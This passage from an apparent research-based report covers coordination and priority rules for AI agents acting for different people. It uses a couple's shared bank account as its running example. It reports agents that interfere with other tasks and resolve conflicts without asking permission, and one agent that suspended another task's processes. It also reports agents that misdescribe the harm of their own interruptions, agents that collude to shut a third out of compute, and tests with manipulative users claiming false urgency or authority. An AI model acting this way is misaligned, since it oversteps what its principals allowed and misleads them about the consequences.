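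The remedy is to rank the agents before they start and send warnings only down the ranking. The higher-ranked agent sets *x* to 4 and stops. The lower-ranked agent receives a warning that *x* is now 4, sets *y* to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if they had taken turns.

Compared with working one after another, agents using this method finished 1.4 times as fast and used 15% more tokens, and their success rate came within 5%. The method relies on agents to judge correctly whether a change matters, and a cheap model misjudged this in 5% of trials. It also requires every action to pass through the same software.

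The method cannot undo payments, so it holds them until every higher-ranked agent has finished. That makes sense for a job with an end, but an agent told to keep a balance above $1,500, like Ben's, never finishes. If Ben's agent ranked above Ana's, her insurance payment could wait forever.

### The order in which requests are settled

Simple locks, reservations and version checks usually favour whichever agent gets in first. A system that collects several requests before answering can use other rules. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, compared five of them in a simulated world where agents compete for places that only one can occupy:

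- **Joint rejection** refuses everyone who asks for the same place.
- **Sequential** settles the requests one by one in a given order, updating the state each time.
- **Fixed ID** ranks the agents by identity numbers that never change.
- **Random tickets** ranks them by lot, before looking at the order of arrival.
- **Rotating slots** shifts the ranking by one place each round.

The researchers first tested whether the order of requests mattered. They ran eight situations, each with six agents, in all 720 possible orders under all five rules, for a total of 28,800 trials. Under the sequential rule, the same requests could lead to as many as six different outcomes. Under the other four rules, with any rankings held fixed, the order did not change the outcome.

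They then ran 2,160 longer simulations of up to 24 rounds each. The hardest standard versions of two tasks gave these results:

| Rule | Agents that got through a doorway (six agents) | Agents that visited a shared spot and returned (four agents) | Agents at the doorway with at least eight failed moves in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rejection | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| Sequential | 90% | 100% | 4% |
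| Fixed ID | 92% | 100% | 8% |
| Random tickets | 90% | 100% | 7% |
| Rotating slots | 89% | 100% | 8% |

Joint rejection treats everyone alike but often leaves them all stuck. The other four rules did about equally well at the doorway, so choosing among them for fairness would have made little difference to performance. In a third task, where agents moved up in a line, they took an average of 5.2 rounds under the sequential rule and 3.2 under every other rule.

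Chen and colleagues also tested places with room for several agents. An older version of their software admitted too many agents in all 72 cases where requests exceeded capacity, the same mistake as in the budget race. Joint rejection prevented this by admitting no agents, while the sequential rule admitted agents until the place was full.

In the company example, joint rejection would refuse both $2,500 orders and leave all $4,000 unspent, and could do so again each time the agents retried. If the system took orders as they arrived, the department with the faster agent would tend to win. Rotating the ranking would give each department a turn, though not necessarily when its purchase was most urgent.

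The agents in these tests followed a fixed script and kept trying to reach the same goal. The researchers also examined 30 earlier runs with language models, but found no cases in the usable data where two agents validly asked for the same place. A language model might respond to a refusal by making a less demanding request, in which case joint rejection might do less harm.

### How well coding agents share work

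The best evidence on whether current AI agents can coordinate comes from programming, where researchers can test the combined result automatically. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 652 tasks created from 12 open-source projects. In each task, a pair of agents had to add different features to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same parts of the code. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other. The researchers then merged the copies and ran tests for both features.

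Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent doing both jobs alone. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Letting agents message each other did not significantly raise their success rate, although they spent up to 20% of their steps on messaging. It did reduce direct clashes between edits. These occurred in 29.4% of pairs when an agent shared a plan in its first message, and in 51.5% otherwise. But agents that agreed on who would edit which lines could still build features that didn't work together. The researchers read 50 failed attempts closely. In 42%, an agent had learned what its partner was doing but carried on as if it had not. In another 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner could not check.

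CooperBench's agents knew that they had a partner. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that is closer to Ana's and Ben's situation. Two agents received requests from separate people, and by default neither agent knew about the other. For example, one person might want a list sorted ignoring capitalisation, and the other might want the option to sort it in reverse. Each agent rewrites the same line of code, and each version works alone, but the two cannot simply be merged. One line can satisfy both requests, much as two instalments satisfy both Ana and Ben.

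On tasks like this, with Claude Opus 4.8, the results were:

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent receives both requests | 62% |
| Two agents work one after the other | 54% |
| Two agents work at once, each aware of the other | 26% |
| Two agents work at once and can exchange messages through a shared file | 20–22% |
| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% |

The best messaging method, with a separate inbox for each agent, reached 32%. Six combinations of openly available models and coding software showed the same gap, averaging 60% with one agent, 19% with two agents working at once unaware of each other, and 60% with two working in turn. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.8, and they may do better. But the tested models did well enough when they had all the information, so lack of programming skill does not explain most of the gap.

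Taking turns recovered most of the loss and used about the same number of tokens. The second agent can see the first one's finished work and fit its own around it. Mediratta and colleagues note that this becomes impractical with hundreds of agents. Turns are more realistic for a couple with only two agents, if neither agent has to wait past a deadline.

### Planning turns before work begins

Agents only need to take turns when their work would clash. Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, tested a program that tries to predict these clashes. Before work starts, the program receives a list of what each of two agents intends to change. It lets them work at the same time if the lists are compatible, and otherwise makes one wait. On 30 pairs of tasks from CooperBench, with three attempts at each, this raised the success rate from 23.3% to 50.0%.

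Most of the benefit came from turn-taking. The program made the agents take turns in 96.7% of cases, including 93.3% of those labelled free of conflict, and always making them take turns worked just as well. A more selective version let more agents work at once, but it blocked any change that an agent had not declared. This stopped 46 of 90 attempts, and success fell to 22.2%. In 45 of the 46 stopped attempts, the agent had declared the right file but not the right part of it.

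Household agents would face the same choice. If Ben's agent declared only that it would "manage the joint account", a cautious checker would make Ana's agent wait before doing almost anything. If Ben's agent declared exact payments instead, the two agents could do more at the same time, but the declaration would fail whenever a bill was a few dollars higher than expected.

Warnings that arrive after the agents have started may be too late. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared them with planning the order in advance. Agents succeeded in one of nine scripted scenarios without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with a plan. When agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to adapt to a change in a shared part of the code, planning helped every time, while warnings never did. Lyu and colleagues had better results with warnings, but their system also ranked the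 agents in advance and could undo misplaced changes.

### What agents can undo

No check catches everything, so agents also need to know which of their actions they can take back. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes, from R0 for merely reading something to R4 for the hardest to reverse, such as sending information to outsiders. An action belongs in R1 only if it allows exact restoration, which has three requirements:

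1. Someone has a full record of how things were before.
2. The person the agent acts for can restore that state without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

If Ben's agent cancels the insurance payment a week before it is due, all three requirements are met. The bank has the details, Ana can schedule the payment again, and the insurer has not noticed the cancellation. Once the due date passes, the third requirement is no longer met, because the insurer has responded to the missed payment by charging $150. Whether an agent can undo a step may therefore depend on how soon it tries.

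Restoring the earlier state can also erase someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi used a program to restore files that an agent had changed and another person had then edited. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file removed both the agent's change and the person's edits. Merging the versions kept edits made to separate paragraphs, but someone still had to resolve overlapping ones. If Ben's agent restored Monday's copy of a shared calendar to correct one mistake, it could delete a dentist's appointment that Ana added on Tuesday.

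Their labels are uncertain. They rated 536 tools that agents can use and put 115 in the most severe class. When one author reviewed 148 of the ratings with the help of AI, he agreed with only 75 and usually chose a more severe class for the rest. Part of the disagreement was over whether outsiders might notice a change and who could reverse it.

### Compensating actions

When an action cannot be erased, a *compensating action* may offset it. A refund, for example, returns the buyer's money, but the sale still happened and the shop may keep a fee. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined provided any way to reverse an agent's steps.

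Database researchers developed the approach for long tasks that cannot happen all at once. They called it a *saga*, a series of small steps that each have a compensating action, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) recounts. If Ana's agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then finds that no cat sitter is available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

It is risky for an agent to wait until a step must be undone before working out how to undo it. RAC criticises an earlier system, *SagaLLM* (2025), for relying on a language model to find the right compensating action and its details, because the model may make them up. In Lyu and colleagues' design, each tool saves the information needed to undo a step before performing it, and has a ready-made procedure for undoing it. Before cancelling a payment, for instance, a tool would save the payee, amount, date and reference number.

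Reversing one agent's steps can disrupt another's plans, so the agents may need to coordinate the reversal too, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out. For example, Ben's agent may have paid for a non-refundable train to the airport before Ana's agent cancels the flight. The paper would require explicit permission for any action whose effects nothing can make up for.

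A *cooling-off period* makes some otherwise irreversible actions reversible. The agent's order takes effect only after a delay, and until then anyone with authority can cancel it at no cost. Scheduling the insurance payment a week ahead already creates such a delay. The delay should be long enough for the other person to see the order, which may mean a day for a household and an hour for an office. A cooling-off period doesn't work for a flight whose price may rise in ten minutes. If both agents can act during the delay, it also gives them more time to reverse each other's actions.

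### A limit on reversals

Systems that restore lost changes can also keep a loop going. In one of Heng's tests, an agent fixed a customer's phone service, and the test then undid the fix without telling the agent. When software detected the reversal and alerted the agent, the agent redid the fix in all 15 attempts. This was the right response because the reversal was an error. But when Ben's agent cancels the insurance payment, a similar alert would lead Ana's agent to schedule it again.

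Letting agents see each other's past changes may not stop them from overwriting each other's work either. In the experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, agents that worked in turn overwrote their partner's work in 15% of hand-overs when they saw only the current code, and in 30% when they also saw the history of edits. When each agent had two turns, seeing the history also raised the share of runs in which one restored overwritten work, from 15% to 39%. The agents often compared their partner's edits with their own instructions and replaced the edits as mistaken attempts. Ben's agent might do the same if it could see who scheduled the payment but not why.

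A simple limit would stop the loop. Suppose the bank allows two reversals over the same bill and then requires both account holders to approve any further change:

1. Ana's agent schedules the $640 payment.
2. Ben's agent cancels it, which is the first reversal.
3. Ana's agent schedules it again, which is the second.
4. Ben's agent tries to cancel it again. The bank refuses and sends both people a message.

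If neither of them replies, the payment goes through and the $12 bank fee comes out of Ben's budget. With a limit of one or three reversals, the payment would have stayed cancelled and Ana would owe $150. The seemingly neutral limit therefore determines who wins by default, and it would be better to choose that default openly. One reason to leave the payment scheduled is that the couple can still cancel it before the due date, but they cannot undo a missed deadline.

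The bank also has to recognise when two orders concern the same bill. If it matches orders by amount, an agent can get around the limit by paying $639. If it matches them only by payee, it may also block two instalments of $320 that would end the dispute. The bank could make an exception for a new plan that both agents accept.

The limit on reversals also needs a time frame, because some reversals are legitimate, as most of those between Wikipedia's bots were. A limit of three reversals per week would have stopped the rapid fight between CyberBot II and AnomieBOT, but not the slow one between Mathbot and FrescoBot. A second, higher limit with no time frame could catch slow fights.

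Each agent could have its own limit, without the bank's help. If Ana's agent stopped after one unexplained cancellation and asked her what to do, the loop would end even if Ben's agent had no limit. But the payment would stay cancelled until she answered, so Ana would be at a disadvantage because her agent stopped first. A limit that the bank or both agents apply equally would avoid this.

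## Priority rules

A *priority rule* sets in advance which of two conflicting instructions prevails, so that the outcome does not depend on something arbitrary, such as how many reversals a bank allows. It is needed only when both instructions are valid.

Software engineers have studied such rules since the 1990s, because in large computer systems many administrators write instructions, called *policies*, for the same machines. *Conflict analysis for management policies* (Lupu and Sloman, 1997) describes a tool that looks for overlapping policies. When one policy takes precedence over another, people can ignore the overlap, so they have fewer conflicts to settle.

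Precedence does not help with every conflict. In one example, a policy lets a manager sign cheques and another lets the same manager approve payments. Together, the policies break the principle that no one person should do both, but they do not contradict each other, so ranking one above the other would not solve the problem.

Lupu and Sloman published a fuller analysis in 1999. *A Survey of Policy Specification Approaches* (Damianou, Bandara and colleagues, 2002), which they co-wrote, summarises the rules proposed in that analysis. One rule is to give every policy a number and let the policy with the highest number win. This is simple when one person assigns all the numbers, but according to the review, several people assigning them can easily produce inconsistent results. For example, Ana might give the insurance a 9 because she saves 10 for emergencies, while Ben gives everything a 10.

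### Seven rules and one cancelled payment

Other rules compare the instructions or the people who gave them. To apply these rules to the insurance payment, suppose Ben set his $1,500 minimum in January and Ana told her agent in March to pay the $640.

| Rule | Whose instruction prevails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranking principal | Neither | Ana and Ben are equals |
| Owner of the resource | Neither, or Ben's | They own the account jointly, but Ben looks after it |
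| First come | Ana's or Ben's | Her agent acted first, but his instruction is older |
| Latest instruction | Ana's | March is later than January |
| More specific instruction | Ana's | It concerns one bill, and his concerns every payment |
| Prohibition over permission | Ben's | He has forbidden a balance below $1,500 |
| Less harmful act | Ana's | Paying costs $12 and cancelling costs $150 |

**Rank** works best in a firm, where a finance director's order can override a department head's. **Ownership** depends on what counts as the resource. Ben has the better claim if it is the account, and Ana if it is the insurance policy. Damianou and colleagues list a related rule that favours the instruction closest to the thing it governs. This would probably favour Ben, whose instruction is about the account itself.

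**First come, first served** is easy to apply, but agents do not reliably respect it. *ClashBench* (2026) tested agents on tasks that needed a resource another task was already using. In the default condition, the agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs and deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those. They often told the user about the conflict but resolved it themselves without asking permission.

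The software a model acts through also affected what it did. When GLM-5.3 faced the same cases in two different programs, its decision about whether to interfere differed in 18.8% of them. In one conflict over computing power, an agent running in Claude Code suspended the other task's processes, while one running in OpenCode only lowered their priority. A household that wants a first-come, first-served rule should therefore have the bank enforce it.

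**Following the latest instruction** suits a single person who changes her mind. Microsoft's *Handling Policy Conflicts*, documentation for its Exchange email servers, describes a system in which a new policy replaces an older one by default, once the administrator confirms the change in a dialog box. Between Ana and Ben, the same rule would keep the loop going, because each new order would prevail only until the next.

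**The more specific instruction** can take priority, since people usually write exceptions as narrower instructions. Dong, Russello and Dulay (2008), in *Flexible Resolution of Authorisation Conflicts in Distributed Systems*, give the example of a university department's printers. Everyone in the department may use every printer, students may not use the colour printers, but PhD students may. All three policies apply to a PhD student, and the most specific one takes priority, so she may print in colour.

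Whoever wrote the printer policies knew the general rule and meant to make exceptions to it. Ana did not know about Ben's minimum, so she could not have meant her instruction as an exception to it. The priority rule also favours careful drafting, since Ben could win next time by naming the insurer and the amount.

Dong and colleagues let an administrator mark a general policy as *final*, so that it overrides more specific ones. If two final policies conflict, the more general one takes precedence. Ben could therefore protect his minimum by marking it final, and Ana could not override it by marking her instruction final too.

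**Prohibition over permission** rests on the assumption that preventing an action does less harm than allowing it. Damianou and colleagues describe this as a "do no harm" approach. The assumption is sensible for deleting files, but in the insurance example, preventing the action costs $150. The wording of an instruction can also change the result. If Ana had told her agent never to let the insurance lapse, she too would have issued a prohibition. Dong and colleagues think that prohibitions might need to take priority in military systems, and permissions in open systems.

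**Preferring the less harmful or more reversible act** is the most sensible of these rules for the insurance case because it is based directly on the consequences. It is also the hardest to apply, because somebody has to estimate those consequences, and agents are poor judges of the consequences of their own actions. In several ClashBench runs, agents described an interruption as temporary, recoverable or routine even though the other task depended on what they had interrupted. Ben's agent could similarly call its cancellation reversible, even on the last evening before the due date.

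Engineers who combine several of these criteria must also decide how much weight to give each. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a paper on automated telephone networks, proposes five: how critical the service is, which policy takes precedence, how urgent the matter is, whether the action is reversible, and how severe its effects would be. It leaves open how to compare controllers whose aims can't be measured on a common scale.

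Each of the seven rules also selects one of the two instructions as it stands, so none would lead to the two instalments of $320, which satisfy both.

### Weights instead of ranks

A more flexible approach compares every available option and gives each principal's interests a weight. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, state it as a formula for a single assistant with several users:

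maximise Σ wᵢUᵢ(a), where a must belong to F

Here *a* is an action, Uᵢ(a) is how good it is for user *i*, and wᵢ is the weight given to that user's interests. F is the set of actions that satisfy the hard constraints, which no benefit can outweigh. For Ana and Ben, one hard constraint might be that the account is never overdrawn.

Each option has a different cost for each of them:

| Option | Cost to Ana | Cost to Ben |
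|---|---|---|
| Pay $640 at once | $0 | $12 |
| Pay in two instalments | $15 | $0 |
| Cancel the payment | $150 | $0 |

If Ana and Ben have equal weights, paying at once is best because it has the lowest total, $12. If Ben's weight is more than 1.25 times Ana's, instalments are better. Cancelling is never best if Ana has any weight, because instalments cost Ben no more and cost her much less.

Strict rank is a special case of the formula in which no gain to a lower-ranked user can make up for a loss to a higher-ranked one. Yang and colleagues write it as a hard constraint that an action may not satisfy a lower-ranked request at the expense of a conflicting higher-ranked one.

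Ranking and weighting give different results if the insurer stops offering instalments. With Ben ranked first, his agent would cancel the payment to save him $12, even though this costs Ana $150. With weights, cancelling would be right only if Ben's weight were more than 12.5 times Ana's. Weights let a large loss to one person count for more than a small gain to another, whatever their ranks, and they also give an answer when two people are equal.

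But someone has to choose the weights, and the agents have to report costs honestly. Ben's agent could get its way by falsely reporting that a low balance would cost him $200. Yang and colleagues take the weights as given. Their experiments test whether models follow fixed rules, but don't address how to weigh preferences that vary in strength from task to task.

### Whether models follow a ranking

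Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on their benchmark, Muses-Bench, in which one assistant serves several users rather than each user having a separate agent. The results are still relevant to Ana and Ben if, for example, a model at their bank receives orders from both their agents and has to apply a priority rule.

The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Following instructions.** Between 2 and 10 users with different levels of authority send requests. A chief executive might order a halt to work on a new product, while an engineer asks to continue it. The model has to decide which requests to accept, and a separate set of tests checks whether it carries them out.
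- **Controlling access.** The model guards something confidential, such as a salary database. It has to serve authorised users and refuse everyone else, including people who claim a permission they do not have.
- **Arranging a meeting.** The model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. In half of the cases it has to ask people when they are free.

The F₁ score measures how well the model accepts the right requests. It is twice the number of requests the model correctly accepted, divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. A model that accepts five requests, including three of the four it should have accepted, scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or 67%. The score for carrying out requests is the share of checkable conditions, such as a 100-word limit, that the answer meets.

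Scores for choosing which requests to accept ranged from 14.8% for Llama 3 8B to 97.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1%, mostly because it left out more than half of the requests it should have accepted.

Nearly all the models carried out requests less accurately when the users' requests conflicted:

| Model | Accuracy with compatible requests | Accuracy with conflicting requests |
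|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |

The conflict may not explain the whole drop. For four models, the researchers repeated the conflict cases with only a top-ranked user's request, to remove the conflict. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, did not meaningfully change for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the conflict cases may contain harder requests.

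Telling the models more about the ranking did not reliably help either. When the models also had a verified list of users and their ranks, plus a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 5.8, and the other two showed no clear change.

The meeting task gave users equal weight, so it is the closest of the three to Ana and Ben's situation. It was also the hardest. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. Four models were also tested with the same calendars but a single organiser, who knew everyone's calendar and spoke for the whole group. They did 15 to 32 points better, so keeping track of several people was a large part of the difficulty.

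All the users and requests in Muses-Bench are invented. Volunteers rated 60 of the access and meeting cases and found most of them plausible, but nobody has shown that the scores predict how a model would handle a real family's bills.

### Enforcing ranks outside the model

If models do not reliably follow a ranking, ordinary software can enforce it for them. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built a system that does this for one assistant with several users. It works in four steps:

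1. A gatekeeper program works out what each user may see, before any model runs.
2. A mediator program ranks the requests and writes a separate plan for each user. The core goals of the top-ranked users are compulsory.
3. A separate run of the model answers each user. It receives that user's plan and requests but not the other users' conversations, so one user cannot slip it instructions meant to affect another.
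4. A checking program blocks any answer that contains something the user may not see. If an answer breaks a condition that software can check, such as a word limit, the model has to try again.

Fan and colleagues tested it on Muses-Bench with four models. With conflicting requests, the accuracy for the top-ranked users rose in every case:

| Model family | Without Harness-MU | With Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|
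| DeepSeek | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini | 58% | 92% |
| GPT | 31% | 78% |

The GPT model's score on compatible requests, where there was no conflict to resolve, rose from 42% to 91%, which is the paper's headline improvement of 48.9 points. The comparison somewhat favours Harness-MU, because its last step lets a model retry after failing the same kind of check that determines its score. But retries account for only part of the gain, since the GPT model had already reached 83% before any retry.

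With Harness-MU, no model gave confidential information to an unauthorised user in any of the access tests. But the GPT model served authorised users only 59% of the time, up from 26%.

Such a system works because every request passes through one program that stores everyone's rank. A household could not simply install it, because Ana's and Ben's agents reach the bank separately. The bank could run the program, or a firm could put it in front of its purchasing system. The program would enforce whatever ranking it received, even if that ranking was bad.

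### When rules go round in a circle

A firm that finds any single rule too crude may want to combine several, for example by letting an instruction prevail if it wins on most of them. This can produce a circle. Suppose three people have given their agents instructions about the same meeting room:

| Instruction | Rank of the person | How specific it is | When it was given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director: keep the room free on Fridays | Highest | Least | Tuesday |
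| Head of Sales: hold a client meeting there this Friday at 3 p.m. | Middle | Most | Monday |
| Support team leader: hold training there this Friday afternoon | Lowest | Middle | Wednesday |

The director's instruction beats the Sales instruction because it has higher rank and is newer. The Sales instruction beats the Support instruction because it has higher rank and is more specific. The Support instruction beats the director's because it is more specific and newer. If the software compares two instructions and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the result depends only on the order of the comparisons.

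Dong and colleagues avoid such circles by requiring a *strict partial order*. No policy may override itself, and if one policy overrides a second and the second overrides a third, the first must also override the third. These rules exclude circles because a circle would make a policy override itself.

The simplest way to meet this requirement is to apply the rules in sequence, using each only to break ties left by the one before. In the printer example, Dong and colleagues first compare how specific the policies are, then give priority to the prohibition if the policies are equally specific. Who wins then depends on the order of the rules. In the meeting room, the director wins if the first rule is rank, Sales if it is specificity, and Support if it is recency.

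A strict partial order may also leave two policies unranked against each other. If they conflict, the method of Dong and colleagues yields neither conclusion, so the firm needs a default or a person who can decide.

### Agents that never get a turn

Under a strict ranking, the lowest-ranked agent may wait forever. Suppose the Sales agent outranks the Support agent and uses up their shared budget every time it is refilled. Support gets nothing, even if it badly needs a purchase and Sales gains little from its own.

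The Harness-MU results do not show how often this happens. When requests conflicted, accuracy averaged over all users was only 14% to 18%, which Fan and colleagues attribute to requests from lower-ranked users that the system had to refuse. But for each of the four models, the top-ranked users' accuracy was about five and a half times this average, as one would expect if everyone else counted as zero, whether or not the system had served them.

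Agents may also try to push others out of the queue. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents competed for hours on shared processors and could pay a fee for guaranteed priority. One agent worked out that it and a second agent could together take all eight remaining cheap hours and leave the third with none. Such an alliance requires at least three agents, so it could form among the agents of three departments but not between those of two people.

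Money can have the same effect as rank. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) considers what happens if the agents of well-resourced users keep taking scarce things such as appointment slots, and suggests that the platform could limit how much each user gets or introduce priority queues. A queue ordered by rank or payment would not help those at the bottom, so the time an agent has waited needs to count as well.

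One way to let a lower-priority agent win sometimes is to give it a point for every round it loses. Suppose the department with more points wins, and Sales wins ties. Sales always has three points, and Support starts with one. Support loses three rounds, reaches four points and wins the fourth. Its points then go back to one. Sales still wins three times out of four, but Support can plan its purchases because it knows when its turn will come. Support's agent could ask for things it doesn't need to collect points, so the firm should count only requests that the department would have had to pay for if it had won.

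### Inflated claims of urgency

Urgency is a good reason to let one agent go first, but only if agents do not claim it all the time. If urgent requests beat ordinary ones and there is no penalty for marking a request as urgent, each agent does better for its principal by marking everything urgent. Once they all do this, the label no longer distinguishes an insurance deadline from a furniture sale.

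Yang and colleagues warn that a model without an explicit rule may also favour assertive wording or users who appear often. The access-control tests include attackers who use urgency and invented authority to get confidential information. Without Harness-MU, the DeepSeek model scored no lower for privacy under these attacks, averaging 96%, compared with 91% when nobody tried to manipulate it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the groups were small and refusing to reveal a salary is a different task from deciding whose payment goes first.

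Ana's agent could support its claim with the insurer's letter, which states the due date and the $150 fee. Ben's agent could do the same with the bank's list of charges. A rule that counts only deadlines and costs documented by a third party would remove much of the incentive to exaggerate. But it would disadvantage people whose reasons are real but undocumented, such as someone who wants to keep money available because she expects to lose her job.

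Another remedy is to limit how many requests each agent can mark as urgent. If the limit were two a month, Ana's agent would probably save one for the insurance. This works without any documents, but it fails in a month when one person has three real emergencies.

### Ties between equals

Spouses usually have equal rank, so the rule that works best in a firm does not help them. The paper on telephone networks lists the same problem, what to do when two controllers are equally critical, as an open question.

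*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, requires people either to write the precedence rule before the system starts or to have the system pass the conflict to a person, rather than letting a model improvise an answer. It also rejects letting agents settle conflicts by talking to each other, on the ground that nobody could audit the result. It ranks the matters passed to a person by putting regulations first, then contracts, then operational rules, and breaks ties with an order fixed in advance.

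A fixed order is predictable and does little harm when ties are rare and unimportant. For a couple sharing an account, though, ties are normal. If the order were alphabetical, Ana would win every dispute with Ben.

SARC also requires people to declare whether an action needs approval from all the principals or any one of them. In the insurance dispute, Ben can block the payment if he and Ana must both approve it, but Ana can make it if either's approval is enough. A couple could let either partner pay bills below $1,000 and require both to approve anything larger.

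They could also keep dividing decisions by subject and add a rule for which subject takes priority when two overlap, such as "bills with a deadline come before the minimum balance". The rule needs only one sentence, but people tend to think of it only after the first quarrel.

Taking turns or tossing a coin is fair over many disputes of similar size. It does badly when the stakes differ, because Ana might win a $5 dispute in May and lose a $150 one in June. Giving both people's interests equal weight handles this better, because it favours whoever has more to lose in each dispute. But if that were usually Ana, she would usually win, and the couple might prefer to trade concessions.

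### Who sets the ranks

Every priority rule favours somebody. Giving priority to the first request favours the person with the faster agent, and giving it to the most specific instruction favours the person who writes better instructions. Letting prohibitions override permissions favours whoever would rather not spend money. The person who chooses the rule can therefore have more influence than the person it ranks first.

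Muses-Bench ranks users by their place in a firm's organisation chart, with a chief executive at level 9 or 10, a manager at 6, a junior engineer at 2 and an intern at 1. Yang and colleagues say they use this ranking only as a test setting and do not recommend it. They warn that ranking by seniority alone could reinforce existing inequalities of power in an organisation. Authority should come from an explicit policy that others can check, based on factors such as ownership, delegation and consent, and users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

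The difference between job title and responsibility matters when a junior employee has an important task. If a payroll assistant has to pay the staff by Friday, her agent's request should outrank a director's wish to buy new chairs that week. In one version of the benchmark, the person with the most junior title had the most authority, and the instructions said authority followed responsibility for the task. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests it partly relied on job titles even after being told not to.

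Parents have authority over their children, so a father's limit on what his teenage daughter's agent may spend can reasonably override her instructions. But if his agent outranked hers on every subject, it could move her medical appointment to make room for a family lunch. Setting ranks separately for each subject avoids this, and the ranks can change as she gets older.

A guest's priority rank should be temporary. A babysitter normally ranks below the parents, but if the children are cold while the parents are out, the heating should follow her instructions rather than a schedule the parents set last winter. Her authority should end automatically when they return.

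Between adult partners, a ranking can become a means of control. If the person who sets up a shared account gets the highest rank by default, Ben could put his agent above Ana's without discussing it with her. His agent could then cancel any payment he disapproved of, and the record of her requests would show him where she shops and travels. His instructions alone would not show that he was controlling her, because a minimum balance meant to stop her from buying a train ticket looks the same as one meant to avoid a bank fee.

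Requiring both partners to approve the ranking helps couples who trust each other, but it gives less protection to someone who agrees out of fear. If removing a rank also needs both partners' approval, the controlling partner can refuse. Either partner should therefore be able to leave the arrangement without the other's consent, and to keep some things outside it from the start, such as a personal account, a phone and medical appointments. The system's operator should also avoid telling the other partner about such a change before it takes effect.

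## Negotiation and prices

Unlike a priority rule, negotiation lets Ana's and Ben's agents change the plan, as with the two instalments, or compensate the side that gives way with money from the other side's budget.

### Offers and the disagreement point

One agent makes an offer, and the other accepts it, rejects it or makes a counter-offer. They continue until they agree or run out of time. An agent makes a *concession* when its new offer is better for the other side than its last one. The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if they don't agree. An agent has no reason to accept an offer that is worse than this for its principal.

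Suppose that without an agreement the cancellation stands, and Ana owes the insurer's $150 fee. Compared with that, the options are worth:

| Option | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $640 at once | $150 | −$12 |
| Pay in two instalments | $135 | $0 |
| Cancel (no agreement) | $0 | $0 |

Ben's agent refuses the full payment because it would leave him $12 worse off. The instalments cost him nothing, so his agent has no reason to object to them. It also has no reason to agree quickly, and a tougher agent might demand some of Ana's $135 first.

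If Ana's budget can compensate Ben's, paying at once becomes possible again. It is the better plan, because the combined gain is $138, compared with $135 for the instalments. The agents then have to decide how to divide the $138.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), worked out which agreement two rational bargainers should reach. Take each side's gain over the disagreement point, multiply the two gains, and choose the agreement with the highest product:

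maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the two sides get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one. Neither side may do worse with the agreement than without it.

If Ana's budget pays Ben's an amount *t* and the insurance payment goes ahead in full, Ana gains 150 − *t* and Ben gains *t* − 12. The two gains add up to 138, so their product is highest when they are equal, at *t* = 81. Each person is then $69 better off than if the payment had stayed cancelled. The $81 covers Ben's $12 bank fee and his $69 gain. The best deal with instalments would give each of them only $67.50.

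If no money can move between the budgets, the product is zero for both the instalments and the cancellation, since Ben gains nothing from either. The instalments still win, because Nash also required that no other agreement could make one side better off without hurting the other. His remaining requirements were:

- Two sides in identical positions get the same gain.
- Measuring one side's gains in different units does not change the agreement.
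- Removing an option that the two sides would not have chosen does not change the agreement either.

Only the product rule meets all of these requirements. The requirement about units would prevent the earlier error, in which Ben's agent counted each of his dollars twice. When agents multiply gains, double-counting Ben's dollars doubles every product, so the same option still has the highest product.

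However, the rule does not protect against false claims about costs. If Ben's agent claimed that the bank fee was $60, the rule would set Ana's payment at $105 instead of $81.

### How concessions lead there

Agents can also reach the Nash solution by making concessions, without anyone calculating it for them. In the Zeuthen strategy, named after the Danish economist who proposed it in 1930, each agent works out what share of its gain it would lose by accepting the other's latest offer. The agent that would lose the smaller share concedes next.

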